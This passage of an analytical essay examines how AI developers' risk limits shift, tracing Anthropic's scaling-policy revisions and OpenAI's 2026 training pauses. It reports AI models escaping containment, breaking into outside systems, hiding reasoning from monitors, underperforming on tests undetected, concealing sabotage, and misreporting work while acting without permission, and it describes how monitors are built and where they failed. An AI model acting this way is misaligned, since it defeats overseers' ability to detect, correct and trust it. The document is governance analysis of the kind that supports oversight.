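The October 2024 revision was looser in some ways and stricter in others. Anthropic lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six and dropped the sixfold margin, because it thought the science of testing couldn't support such a precise figure. Early signs that a model could copy itself and survive without human help no longer triggered level 3 protections. But Anthropic now had to make a positive case that a model was far from a threshold, and add safeguards if it couldn't. Because of this rule, Claude Opus 4 launched with misuse classifiers.

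Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) took effect in May 2025, the month Anthropic released Opus 4. It no longer required level 3 security to protect against theft by sophisticated insiders. Previously, Anthropic had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that the main biological danger at this level came from large numbers of users getting past the safeguards, which a jailbreak could cause more easily than a theft.

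Either change could mean that Anthropic's risk tolerance rose, or that its tolerance stayed the same and its estimate of the danger improved. Anthropic's risk estimates from before and after each revision would help distinguish the two, but the policy doesn't include numerical estimates. The timing of the insider change is suspicious but doesn't prove that the tolerance rose, since a company is most likely to notice a needless requirement when it first has to meet it.

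The threshold for AI that does AI research moved further. Under version 2.2, a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher would have required level 3 security and a written case that Anthropic had reduced the risks from misaligned models to acceptable levels. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but said in its log of policy changes that this was becoming harder to rule out (Anthropic, 2026). Two weeks later it rewrote the whole policy.

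Under version 3.4, a model crosses the research threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI has probably doubled the pace of progress. Anthropic clarified in July 2026 that the threshold isn't crossed if AI speeds up research while overall progress stays constant or slows for other reasons. Anthropic still addresses misalignment through a separate new threshold, which covers misaligned models in sensitive positions and applies as soon as serious sabotage is plausible. But under that threshold it mainly promises to report on its models and how it monitors them, and it doesn't promise to stop if the findings are bad.

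### Version 3.0 and the significant lead

The February 2026 rewrite separated what Anthropic would do regardless of its competitors from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic remained committed to its level 3 protections against chemical and biological misuse, whatever its competitors did. The more ambitious measures became recommendations that Anthropic "cannot commit to following" alone.

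Anthropic mainly argued that one company's pause might make the world less safe. If careful developers stopped while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace, and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research on the strongest models. Anthropic added that US politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and that the strictest protections might be impossible for a single company. It cited a RAND report that called the highest standard of security for model weights "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would undermine the policy's purpose.

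Two promises to delay remain. They apply only to models that cross the research threshold, and they depend on competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | To delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has contained the risk | To delay until its own protections are at least as good |
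| A competitor is close and its safety measures are weak or unknown | No promise to delay |

The two promises don't cover the case in the last row, where a fixed limit would matter most. Since version 3.1, Anthropic has stated that it remains free to pause in any circumstances, and in version 3.4 it adds that it would strongly consider doing so.

The clause about Anthropic's lead closely resembles the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which the leader takes as many precautions as it can without losing its lead. In the model, precautions shrink gradually as the lead does, whereas Anthropic's promise ends all at once when the company stops believing that its lead is significant. Anthropic hasn't defined how large a significant lead is.

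Anthropic had already moved in this direction by 2025. Under version 1.0, it had to ignore other companies' models. In a footnote to version 2.2, it reserved the right to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent ones, on the grounds that its own contribution to the risk would be small. If it did so, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

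Whether that contribution would be small depends on the kind of risk. Someone who can already get help with a weapon from a rival's model gains little from Claude, so weaker safeguards at Anthropic might hardly change the total. But a misaligned model can cause harm whatever other companies' models do. If rivals' systems carry a 10% chance of catastrophe over some period and Anthropic lets its own independent risk rise from 1% to 5%, the total rises from 10.9% to 14.5%. The argument from small contributions is much weaker for misalignment, yet Anthropic's commitments don't distinguish between the two kinds of risk.

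If this argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, both Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body, must approve the risk report. Anthropic must also describe how competitors affected its reasoning, and it has promised to disclose when it thinks its models pose significant risks in absolute terms.

Anthropic now also sets public safety goals, which it describes as targets rather than hard commitments. One goal was to build an automated method for finding jailbreaks that could match everyone in its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met this goal in October, almost three months early. Under the 2023 policy, progress on protections led directly to permission to train or release. The new goals have no such link, so if Anthropic released a model sooner because of this advance, no written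 rule would show it.

### Was the promise binding?

The rewrite disappointed many people who had treated the policy as a promise. Williams and Freund call it the most significant update so far in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI blog post. The newsletter writer thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers believe Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such commitments by AI companies worthless. He thinks the Wall Street Journal's account, that Anthropic retreated under competitive pressure, leaves a lot out but "doesn't seem wrong".

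An Anthropic employee who had pushed for the change defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He argues that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers weren't making similar ones. But he accepts that people easily got the impression that Anthropic had bound itself to keep those commitments, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

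A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* replied that the impression that the policy was binding was not accidental. The commenter said Anthropic employees had told them more than a dozen times that it bound the company, often when answering complaints that Anthropic had broken a vaguer promise not to advance AI capabilities.

The 2023 text only partly supports the defence. Anthropic reserved the right to change the policy with its board's approval, but the loosening it foresaw was for an emergency on the scale of a reckless rogue state, a much narrower case than competitors having weaker commitments. The 2025 footnote supports the defence better. Readers who relied on the first version had good reason to expect that ordinary competition wouldn't move the limit.

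Anthropic's changes to its policy matter for the argument about offsets, whether or not they were ethical. If a company can change its limit whenever the limit becomes hard to keep, the limit predicts the company's behaviour only while it is easy to keep. Anthropic's level 3 safeguards were fairly easy to implement, since the company says it could do so alone at reasonable cost. It rewrote the policy before reaching the levels it expected to be much harder.

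### The same movement at other companies

Other developers have such clauses too. In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. In its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025, Google DeepMind described some of its protections as recommendations for the industry, because they would protect society only if all relevant companies adopted them. OpenAI's clause at least sets a minimum, but that minimum falls whenever the other developer's protections do.

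The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which seven outside experts graded nine companies, concludes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided pledges to pause on their own, some citing competitors. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks, so its standards are demanding. It gave Anthropic the highest grade for its safety framework (B−, against C+ for OpenAI and C for Google DeepMind) but urged it to reverse the change to its pause commitments. The companies' thresholds also differ so much that outsiders struggle to compare them. Without an agreed scale, it would be hard to check whether a company that lowered its protections to match a rival's had lowered them further than that.

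### "Very low" and "low"

Anthropic gives its risk judgements in words. In its system cards, it rated the overall alignment risk as "very low" for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, and "low" for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September. If the words mean the same thing in both documents, Anthropic accepted more risk in September than in July.

A rise in rated risk from "very low" to "low" wouldn't fit a limit fixed at "very low", but it would fit one fixed at "low". A company with the looser limit could release a model well below it in July, then use the remaining room to release a stronger one in September, as the fixed-risk rule predicts. Two ratings aren't enough to tell whether there is a limit above "low".

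The policy doesn't define "very low" or "low" or attach a probability to either. If "very low" meant less than one chance in 1,000 and "low" less than one in 100, a model at 0.11% would get the same rating as one at 0.9% but a different rating from one at 0.09%. Anthropic may also have become more careful in its assessments. During 2026, developers learned that their models had broken into other companies' systems during tests, which would be a reason to raise the risk estimate for every model, including those already on sale.

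The ratings are therefore weak evidence that Anthropic's tolerance rose. They are somewhat better evidence that it doesn't aim for exactly the same level of risk each time, because a company with that aim would try to describe the risk precisely enough to compare. In June, Anthropic rated the misalignment risk of Mythos 5 as "very low" but higher than before, so a single phrase can cover a real increase in risk.

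A fairer comparison would give both models the same alignment tests and use the same risk calculation for both, preferably done by someone outside the company. The Future of Life Institute recommends that Anthropic replace its qualitative thresholds with numbers tied to risk. Even rough estimates, such as 0.1–1% for one model and 0.5–3% for the next, would show a probable increase and how uncertain Anthropic was.

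### The probabilities that leaders give

Some company leaders have estimated the danger of AI in general. Amodei said on a podcast in October 2023 that the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation might be between 10% and 25%. At an Axios event in September 2025, he put the chance of things going really badly at 25%. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said in early 2025 that there was a 20% chance of annihilation.

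The two men gave similar estimates, but their companies behaved differently. Amodei gave his first estimate a month after Anthropic promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind. His second, about five months before Anthropic dropped that promise, was no lower. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI and gave the company an F overall. We can therefore infer little from such estimates about how careful a company will be.

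The estimates also don't measure how much risk a company is willing to add, because they cover every developer and many years of development. In the race that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues describe, a firm may think the total risk is 25% and still join because it expects the others to go ahead anyway. If Amodei thought Anthropic's participation lowered the total from 26% to 25%, he could consistently keep building while accepting almost no risk from his own company. Someone who thought Anthropic's participation raised the total from 15% to 25% would consider the same behaviour reckless.

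By November 2026 Amodei was objecting to the idea that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the risk depends on the choices of developers and governments. According to thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei also writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Thezvi answers that Amodei has to believe this to justify Anthropic's strategy. The belief is compatible with a forecast of 25% if Amodei expects many people to choose badly. But if the risk depends on choices, it is fair to ask a company what level it has chosen, and Anthropic's policy doesn't give one.

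### A limit that moves with competitors

Anthropic's risk tolerance is best described as a target that moves with competitors. The 2023 version of its policy fits the description of a fixed target well, at least on paper, but Anthropic has since written its rivals' behaviour into its rules for the most dangerous models. That change goes beyond better information about its own systems, because even if its tests showed the same danger, Anthropic's promise to delay would depend on how close the next company was.

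Anthropic has accepted expense and inconvenience that having no risk target at all would not explain. Its classifiers use computing power and annoy customers, and it kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public for weeks when no rival was selling a comparable model. It also promises to maintain its protections against biological misuse whatever competitors do. These protections are a minimum standard for safeguards, which is closer to a safety budget than to a constant level of risk, because the same protections leave more risk as models improve.

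Anthropic's delay of its next model in November 2026 is harder to interpret. Amodei said no incident had prompted it, and nothing in the public account suggests that either promise to delay had been triggered. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company was also facing growing criticism from the AI safety community. Its shares rose on news of the delay. A delay that pleases critics and investors is weaker evidence of a company's risk tolerance than one that loses it customers.

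Anthropic wrote in version 3.4 of the policy that it had not yet faced the situation it fears, in which it would have to pause while careless rivals continued. The evidence that its limit moves is therefore mostly what Anthropic says it would do.

If Anthropic does what it says, the effect of a safety advance will depend on the company's lead over its competitors. Anthropic has promised that if its lead is significant, it will wait until it can argue that the risk is contained. A technique that made the argument possible six months sooner would let it proceed up to six months sooner, which could offset much of the reduction in risk. If a careless rival were close behind, Anthropic might not be waiting for safety at all, and the same technique would lower the risk of a model that was coming out anyway.

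## Pauses and releases at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped work because of risk in 2026, so we can compare what they did with what they had written and see which of the three decision rules fits best.

### OpenAI's summer pause

Fortune (2026) reported that in July, AI agents OpenAI was testing attacked the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services. On 7 August, OpenAI found a second reason for caution, as it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was still developing, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026).

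OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two risk levels, High and Critical. OpenAI promises not to release a High model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risk of severe harm. For a Critical model, it must also do this during development, even if it never plans to release the model. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a broad goal.

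OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes what the company stopped:

1. Right after the attack, it stopped running its strongest models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then cleared each kind of work separately.
2. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.
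3. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer, and used smaller runs to test its safeguards.

OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). The requirements included stronger isolation from the internet and more monitoring. Detectors read the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that use more computing power. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, the company expects them to pause the work. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

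This is close to the fixed-risk rule. If OpenAI had had this isolation and monitoring in July, it would have had little reason to hold the largest run until 28 August, so earlier containment research would have saved weeks. The safety-budget rule fits less well, because OpenAI waited for particular safeguards instead of spending a set amount of time or money.

The July attack is weaker evidence than the August finding, because a company that cared only about its reputation might also have paused after a public scandal. But on 7 August Astra had done no known harm, and OpenAI tightened its controls because of test results. From that date it required monitoring whenever Astra used tools, and on 18 August many Astra workloads were still on hold until engineers could move them to the new environments.

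### Releasing a model at the Critical level

On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was its first model at the Critical level. Two days later, 27 days after its first warning, it began to release the model as GPT-6 Astra. At first only a small group of testers got the strongest cybersecurity features, with more defenders to follow. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards could interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

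Releasing a more dangerous class of model, such as Astra, increases the risk OpenAI accepts only if its safeguards have improved less than the model's ability to do damage.

In OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, refused 59%. The share that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%, almost a factor of five. With refusals as the only safeguard, the misuse risk would stay the same if each successful request to Astra did about five times as much damage, and would rise if it did ten times as much. OpenAI also uses classifiers and restricts risky accounts, which lowers the risk further, but it has given no estimate of how much more damage Astra could do.

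OpenAI's own rules barred it from releasing Astra without enough safeguards, so the safeguards made the release possible. Some of their benefit therefore went toward putting a stronger model on the market. "Sufficiently minimized" could describe the same level of risk for GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, or two quite different levels.

### Better behaved and harder to monitor

Developers look for bad behaviour partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working, and Astra also made this safeguard less reliable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the launch, reports that Astra controls this text better than GPT-5.6 Sol does and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When researchers told Astra to evade their monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes hid sabotage.

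OpenAI released Astra anyway, arguing that its behaviour had improved. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's own programming tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. That figure is hard to interpret if the monitor that raises the flags relies partly on the models' written reasoning. Suppose Sol misbehaves 100 times and the monitor flags 90 of those acts. If Astra misbehaves 60 times and the monitor flags 45, the number of flags halves, but the number of undetected acts rises from 10 to 15.

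Another test doesn't depend on reading the models' reasoning. OpenAI gave both models very hard hacking tasks and planted tempting targets outside the assignment. Without its production safeguards, Sol pursued the targets in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. This is good evidence that Astra behaves better, unless it avoided the targets because it recognised that they were planted.

Transformer quotes OpenAI admitting that if Astra tried to underperform secretly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". It also quotes Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, saying he was "very worried" that Astra was already doing this on safety tasks it disliked. According to Fast Company Middle East, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that larger models naturally explain less of their work in plain language, but that the company needed new methods to make them explain more.

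For a company with a fixed limit, worse measurement is a reason to hold back. In the earlier example of a 2% limit, the highest acceptable risk estimate would fall from 1.18% to 0.68% if a model that can hide its abilities raised the standard error from 0.5 to 0.8 percentage points. OpenAI may have thought that Astra's better behaviour lowered the risk by more than that. But it treats a model's alignment as its main protection and monitoring as an extra layer, and it relies on tests to judge how well aligned the model is.

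David Robinson, who led the writing of Astra's safety report, resigned from OpenAI, according to thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*. Robinson said that AI companies aren't being nearly careful enough, and he blamed their culture more than any particular rule. His criticism is too general to show that OpenAI broke its own standard with Astra, but it is a reason not to take the company's word that the standard was high.

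### Eleven days in September

On 20 September an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access during training. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its strongest models, and resumed both on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of its own agents try to break out of the training environment. They escaped, moved between systems and reached the internet. This was possible partly because OpenAI had kept some connections between its training systems and the internet for purposes such as logging when it reduced them after July, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. The agents found weaknesses in almost every one of those services. OpenAI then repaired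 the flaws, tightened the network and improved its monitoring.

The September incident came 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run under the new requirements. OpenAI's safeguards were weaker than it thought, so part of the safety gain that justified the August restart did not exist. Even if OpenAI's risk limit was the same in August and September, the real risk in early September was higher than the company believed.

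OpenAI's account of the October restart comes closer than most company documents to describing a risk it would accept. OpenAI reported that its agents had found no route to the internet that they could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". That statement would still be true if they had found a route that took real effort to exploit or one that set off an alarm. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had found new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

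OpenAI now trains its strongest models without internet access and gives them stored copies of web pages instead. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that the restriction will last until improvements in OpenAI's safeguards "justify broader internet access", and that the company didn't explain what would qualify. OpenAI has therefore already said that it will use part of a future safety gain to loosen a restriction. Outsiders will see when it does so, but they won't be able to tell whether the risk has returned to its earlier level.

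On 28 September, three days before the restart, OpenAI had proposed a more formal test. In OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally this would amount to a safety case, a full, evidence-based argument about risk of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star". The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists some of the contents:

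- removing training tasks that reward cheating
- testing the containment with the models themselves
- tracking whether a model knows that it is being tested, with thresholds that block further work
- monitoring that can pause a run automatically.

The guidelines cover training, where the newest dangers lie, but not release or internal use. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute warned in October that progress had outpaced several practices for managing risk, especially as risks now appear during development. If OpenAI pauses a training run until someone can write a convincing safety case, it will be following a rule much like Anthropic's from 2023, and better safety research will let the run restart sooner.

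### The model OpenAI didn't release

Also on 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model was worse than GPT-6 Astra in two ways, as quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. It was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also pressed ahead without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI said the decision was unrelated to the model behind the September pause.

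OpenAI may have based this decision on a rule that each new model must be at least as well aligned as the last. Such a rule would work against offsets, because any improvement in alignment would become the minimum for the next model, and OpenAI couldn't later release a more capable model that behaved worse. But any such rule didn't cover monitorability, since OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra even though it was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol.

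Another explanation is product quality. Altman said on television that the decision was part of the "normal course" of business because the model would not have been good for users. Even a company unconcerned with safety might hold back an assistant that misreports its work and exceeds its instructions, just as it would hold back one that crashes. As with human feedback, the same improvement makes the product both safer and more useful, so the motive is hard to identify.

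How much OpenAI lost by the decision might help to distinguish the two explanations. thezvi thought the decision left Anthropic in a strong position with Claude Opus 5.5, so OpenAI gave up something. But GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for less than a month, and OpenAI hoped to train later models from the same base, so it may have lost only the last stage of the work.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after the report. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026), it scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost, and its basic prices were 20% lower. *OpenAI a lansat GPT-6.2 Astra și Sol* (2026), a Romanian news report, says that OpenAI found the model much better at detecting and exploiting software flaws, and added filters for that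 reason. GPT-6 Astra had also brought both more danger and more protection.

### From safeguard to release

For each pause, the table lists the measures the company cited and the next major model it released. Fable 5.1 is listed with Anthropic's own pause.

| What stopped | Restart | Measures cited | Next release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training of models meant for release, for two weeks | By 18 August | Isolation, wider monitoring, more alignment training | GPT-6 Astra, at least 16 days later |
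| OpenAI's largest training run | 28 August | New requirements for the training environment | GPT-6 Astra, 6 days later |
| OpenAI's frontier training and internal use | 1 October | Attacks by its own agents, repairs, no internet access | GPT-6.2 Astra, 47 days later |
| Anthropic's outside cyber tests and some training | About 31 August | Containment, monitoring, rules for outside testers | Claude Fable 5.1, 1 day later |

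OpenAI's largest run was for later versions of Astra, and Fable 5.1 must have been almost finished when Anthropic restarted its training, so the short gaps between restart and release don't mean that a safeguard led to a product within days. Only the 47 days before GPT-6.2 Astra were long enough for much of the model's training to have depended on the restart, and OpenAI hasn't published when that training took place.

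OpenAI's two-week and 11-day pauses took up 25 of the 119 days between 21 July, when it disclosed the attack, and 17 November, or about a fifth. This is only a rough measure of how much the company slowed down. It overstates the slowdown because smaller-scale work continued in August, but it leaves out the longer wait for the largest run and the cost of monitoring. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published the day after the GPT-6.2 launch, acknowledged that the company's new requirements slow releases. A developer following the no-restraint rule wouldn't accept such a delay unless customers or regulators demanded it.

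### Anthropic's pause

Anthropic began reviewing records of its own tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. On 30 July it reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems, and on 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported another from its own testing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the first three to a mistake in the setup of an outside company's test environment. In all four cases the models were running without their cyber safeguards by design.

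Anthropic halted cyber evaluations by outside organisations and paused its riskier training environments. The training pause affected unreleased models and lasted several weeks, according to Nolan (2026). ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that the company announced on 31 August that testing would resume, with changes to containment and monitoring, and new rules for outside testers. The company also moved 150 product engineers to work mainly on security.

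Stopping the evaluations protected other companies, but it also deprived Anthropic of information about how dangerous its models were. A company that relies on tests to keep risk below a limit can't suspend them for long without stopping releases or accepting more uncertainty.

The timing suggests that Anthropic had not been holding risk at a chosen level. The earliest incident took place in April and went unnoticed for about three months, as the office of US Representative Casar pointed out in a letter to the company. The office also argued that nothing in Anthropic's reply suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic concedes that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It has added tests for such behaviour but says that the most worrying behaviours remain difficult to find in advance.

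A limit also fails if nobody switches the safeguard on. Anthropic's blocking classifiers for biological weapons did not run on conversations with its contractors from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. During those months, Anthropic could believe it was meeting its own minimum while part of its traffic lacked this protection.

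The same article reports that on 14 August Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". The change covered the company's models in general, which makes it more likely that the ratings for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 differ because of a new assessment as much as a worse model.

Anthropic also disclosed that it had built a more capable model than Mythos 5, called Model 2, and doesn't plan to sell it (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2*, 2026). As with Mythos 5, limiting access doesn't remove the risk of theft, or of harm from the model's own actions if Anthropic uses it internally.

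### Calls for a common slowdown

On 12 September Amodei published the first part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he called for AI companies to bring in outside evaluators, coordination between companies on the speed of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators unilaterally. ANI reported that Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would match that commitment. According to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied a few days later that the industry didn't need a common slowdown, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns.

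Zuckerberg's position makes sense if every company has a sound limit of its own and keeps to it. The September escape at OpenAI and the April incident at Anthropic are reasons to doubt this, because both companies had been running risks they didn't know about. Amodei and Altman promised only what a company can do without its rivals. Neither promised to slow down, and the White House Accord later that month didn't require it. Outside evaluators could still matter, because in Fudenberg and Koh's model firms find it easier to stop when each can see what the other is doing.

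OpenAI was thinking about its rivals even while it was pausing. When it announced its August measures, Pachocki told reporters of an "incredible feeling of urgency" to advance the field and to prepare for the same kind of development elsewhere, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

After OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, thezvi suggested that Anthropic respond by releasing no new Opus or Mythos-level model until the end of the year, unless OpenAI or another rival moved first. When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks later, it compared the model with Claude Fable 5.2, so Anthropic had already released a successor to Fable 5.1. If Anthropic held back in response to OpenAI's restraint, it didn't do so for long. Anthropic announced its delay on 30 November, after OpenAI had a new flagship on sale.

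## How the size of the prize changes the risk accepted

OpenAI and Anthropic both gave something up when they paused, and how much a company gives up by pausing depends on what it expects to gain by going ahead. That expected gain, the prize, also affects how much risk is worth taking.

Take a developer that can either launch a powerful system or leave things as they are, and suppose that a catastrophe is worth nothing to it. Launching is better if the chance of success times the value of success exceeds the value of the present. The highest risk worth taking is therefore

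break-even risk = 1 − (value now / value after success)

The break-even risk is 50% if success is worth twice as much as the developer's present position, 75% if it is worth four times as much, and 9% if it is worth only a tenth more. Only the ratio of the two values matters, so the break-even risk stays the same if both double.

Safety work can tip a developer's decision to launch. Suppose that success is worth twice the present and the system carries a 60% risk. The developer doesn't launch, so the public faces no risk. If researchers cut the risk to 45%, the developer launches and the public faces that 45% risk, while the developer's expected payoff rises only from 1 to 1.1. This is the dangerous valley that Guest and colleagues describe, except that here the developer's risk limit is derived from the size of its prize.

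A larger prize can lead a developer to launch without any safety work. If the risk stays at 45% and the value of success rises from 1.5 to 2 times the value of the present, the break-even risk rises from 33% to 50% and the developer launches. An outsider who saw only the launch might conclude that the technology had become safer.

People who agree about the danger can accept very different risks. A commenter on *Notes on risk compensation* argued that people in AI safety are much more likely than the public to expect huge benefits from safe artificial general intelligence. Someone who thinks success would be ten times as good as the present breaks even at a 90% risk of losing everything. So the people who worry most about AI may also be willing to accept the most risk.

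### Growth against extinction

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asked how much risk of extinction would be worth taking for much faster economic growth. Jones, an economist at Stanford, supposed that AI raises growth to 10% a year, against about 2% in the United States over the past 150 years, and that each year of using it carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. He made up the 1%, and chose the 10% to give AI the benefit of the doubt. Society then decides how long to use the AI:

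1. Another year of use raises everyone's consumption by 10%.
2. It also costs a 1% chance of losing everything. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about six times what an average person consumes in a year, so the cost is about 6% of a year's consumption, and using the AI is worthwhile.
3. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more compared with what they consume.
4. When it is worth ten times a year's consumption, the cost reaches 10% and society should stop.

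How much risk society should accept depends on how quickly extra income loses its value. Under log utility, a common assumption in economics, each doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing. The value of life then rises so slowly that consumption has to grow 55-fold before society should stop. That takes 40 years, with a one-in-three chance of extinction along the way.

With stronger risk aversion, each doubling adds less than the one before. If each adds half as much as the last, society stops after 4.5 years, at a total risk of 4%. If each adds a quarter as much, society stops after 2.4 years, at a risk of 2%.

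Jones also tried a yearly risk of 2%. The expected loss from using the AI for another year is then 12% of a year's consumption from the start, which exceeds the 10% gain, so society never uses the AI. A safety advance that cuts the yearly risk from 2% to 1% therefore raises the total risk from zero to 33% under log utility. The table continues the calculation with his formulas.

| Yearly risk | Total risk accepted if each doubling of income adds the same (log utility) | If each adds half as much as the last | If each adds a quarter as much |
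|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 33% | 4% | 2% |
| 0.5% | 50% | 5% | 3% |
| 0.25% | 57% | 4% | 2% |
| 0.1% | 61% | 3% | 1% |

Under log utility, safety work keeps raising the total risk towards 63%, because the model is then mathematically the same as Trammell's with k = 6. The bottom figure requires 940 years of 10% growth, so it indicates only the direction. In the other two columns, the total stays between 1% and 5% while the yearly risk falls to a tenth, so the society there comes fairly close to a fixed risk tolerance without choosing a target.

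### Money and years of life

Jones then considered a one-time risk of extinction when AI is adopted, using the break-even formula to compare the whole future with AI to the whole future without it. Without AI, incomes grow by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, so life expectancy is 100 years. The table gives the highest risk worth taking.

| How extra income loses value | AI raises growth to 10% | AI brings infinite income at once | AI raises growth to 10% and halves the death rate |
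|---|---|---|---|
| Close to log utility | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| Each doubling adds half as much | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| Each doubling adds a quarter as much | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With stronger risk aversion, even infinite income raises wellbeing only modestly. In the middle row, a present life is worth 6 units of wellbeing and an infinitely rich one is worth 7, which gives a break-even risk of 14%. Ordinary growth would supply half of that gain, so Jones puts the break-even risk at 7.1%.

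Longer life doesn't lose its value in this way. Jones discounts the future by 1% a year, and the annual death rate is another 1%, so all future years together are worth 50 present years. Halving the death rate raises this to 67, a third more, which gives a break-even risk of 25% even without extra income.

Jones's slides for a later talk, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), round the risk that risk-averse people would accept to "2% or less" without the health gains and 25% with them. The first figure fits only the bottom row, but the health gains greatly raise the accepted risk in both rows. A developer that expects mainly profits should therefore accept much less risk than one that expects to cure cancer, unless extra money remains almost as valuable to it as it gets richer.

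Caring more about the distant future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. If AI only raises income, a lower discount rate makes extinction a greater loss and lowers the acceptable risk. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90% in one of Jones's examples, because so many future people would live longer.

Jones acknowledges that his calculation treats a 10% chance of extinction like the certain death of a tenth of the population. Many people think extinction is worse, and treating it as worse would lower all the figures. He also leaves out the option of waiting while safety work reduces the risk.

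In simulations from his 2025 slides, with an extinction risk of between 0% and 2%, the best level of safety spending averaged 8% of national income, even for people who cared only about themselves, though in a third of the runs it was zero. But the model assumes that growth from AI doesn't depend on safety spending, so faster development can't offset the gains in safety. If developers responded as in the log-utility column, much of that money would buy faster growth instead of survival.

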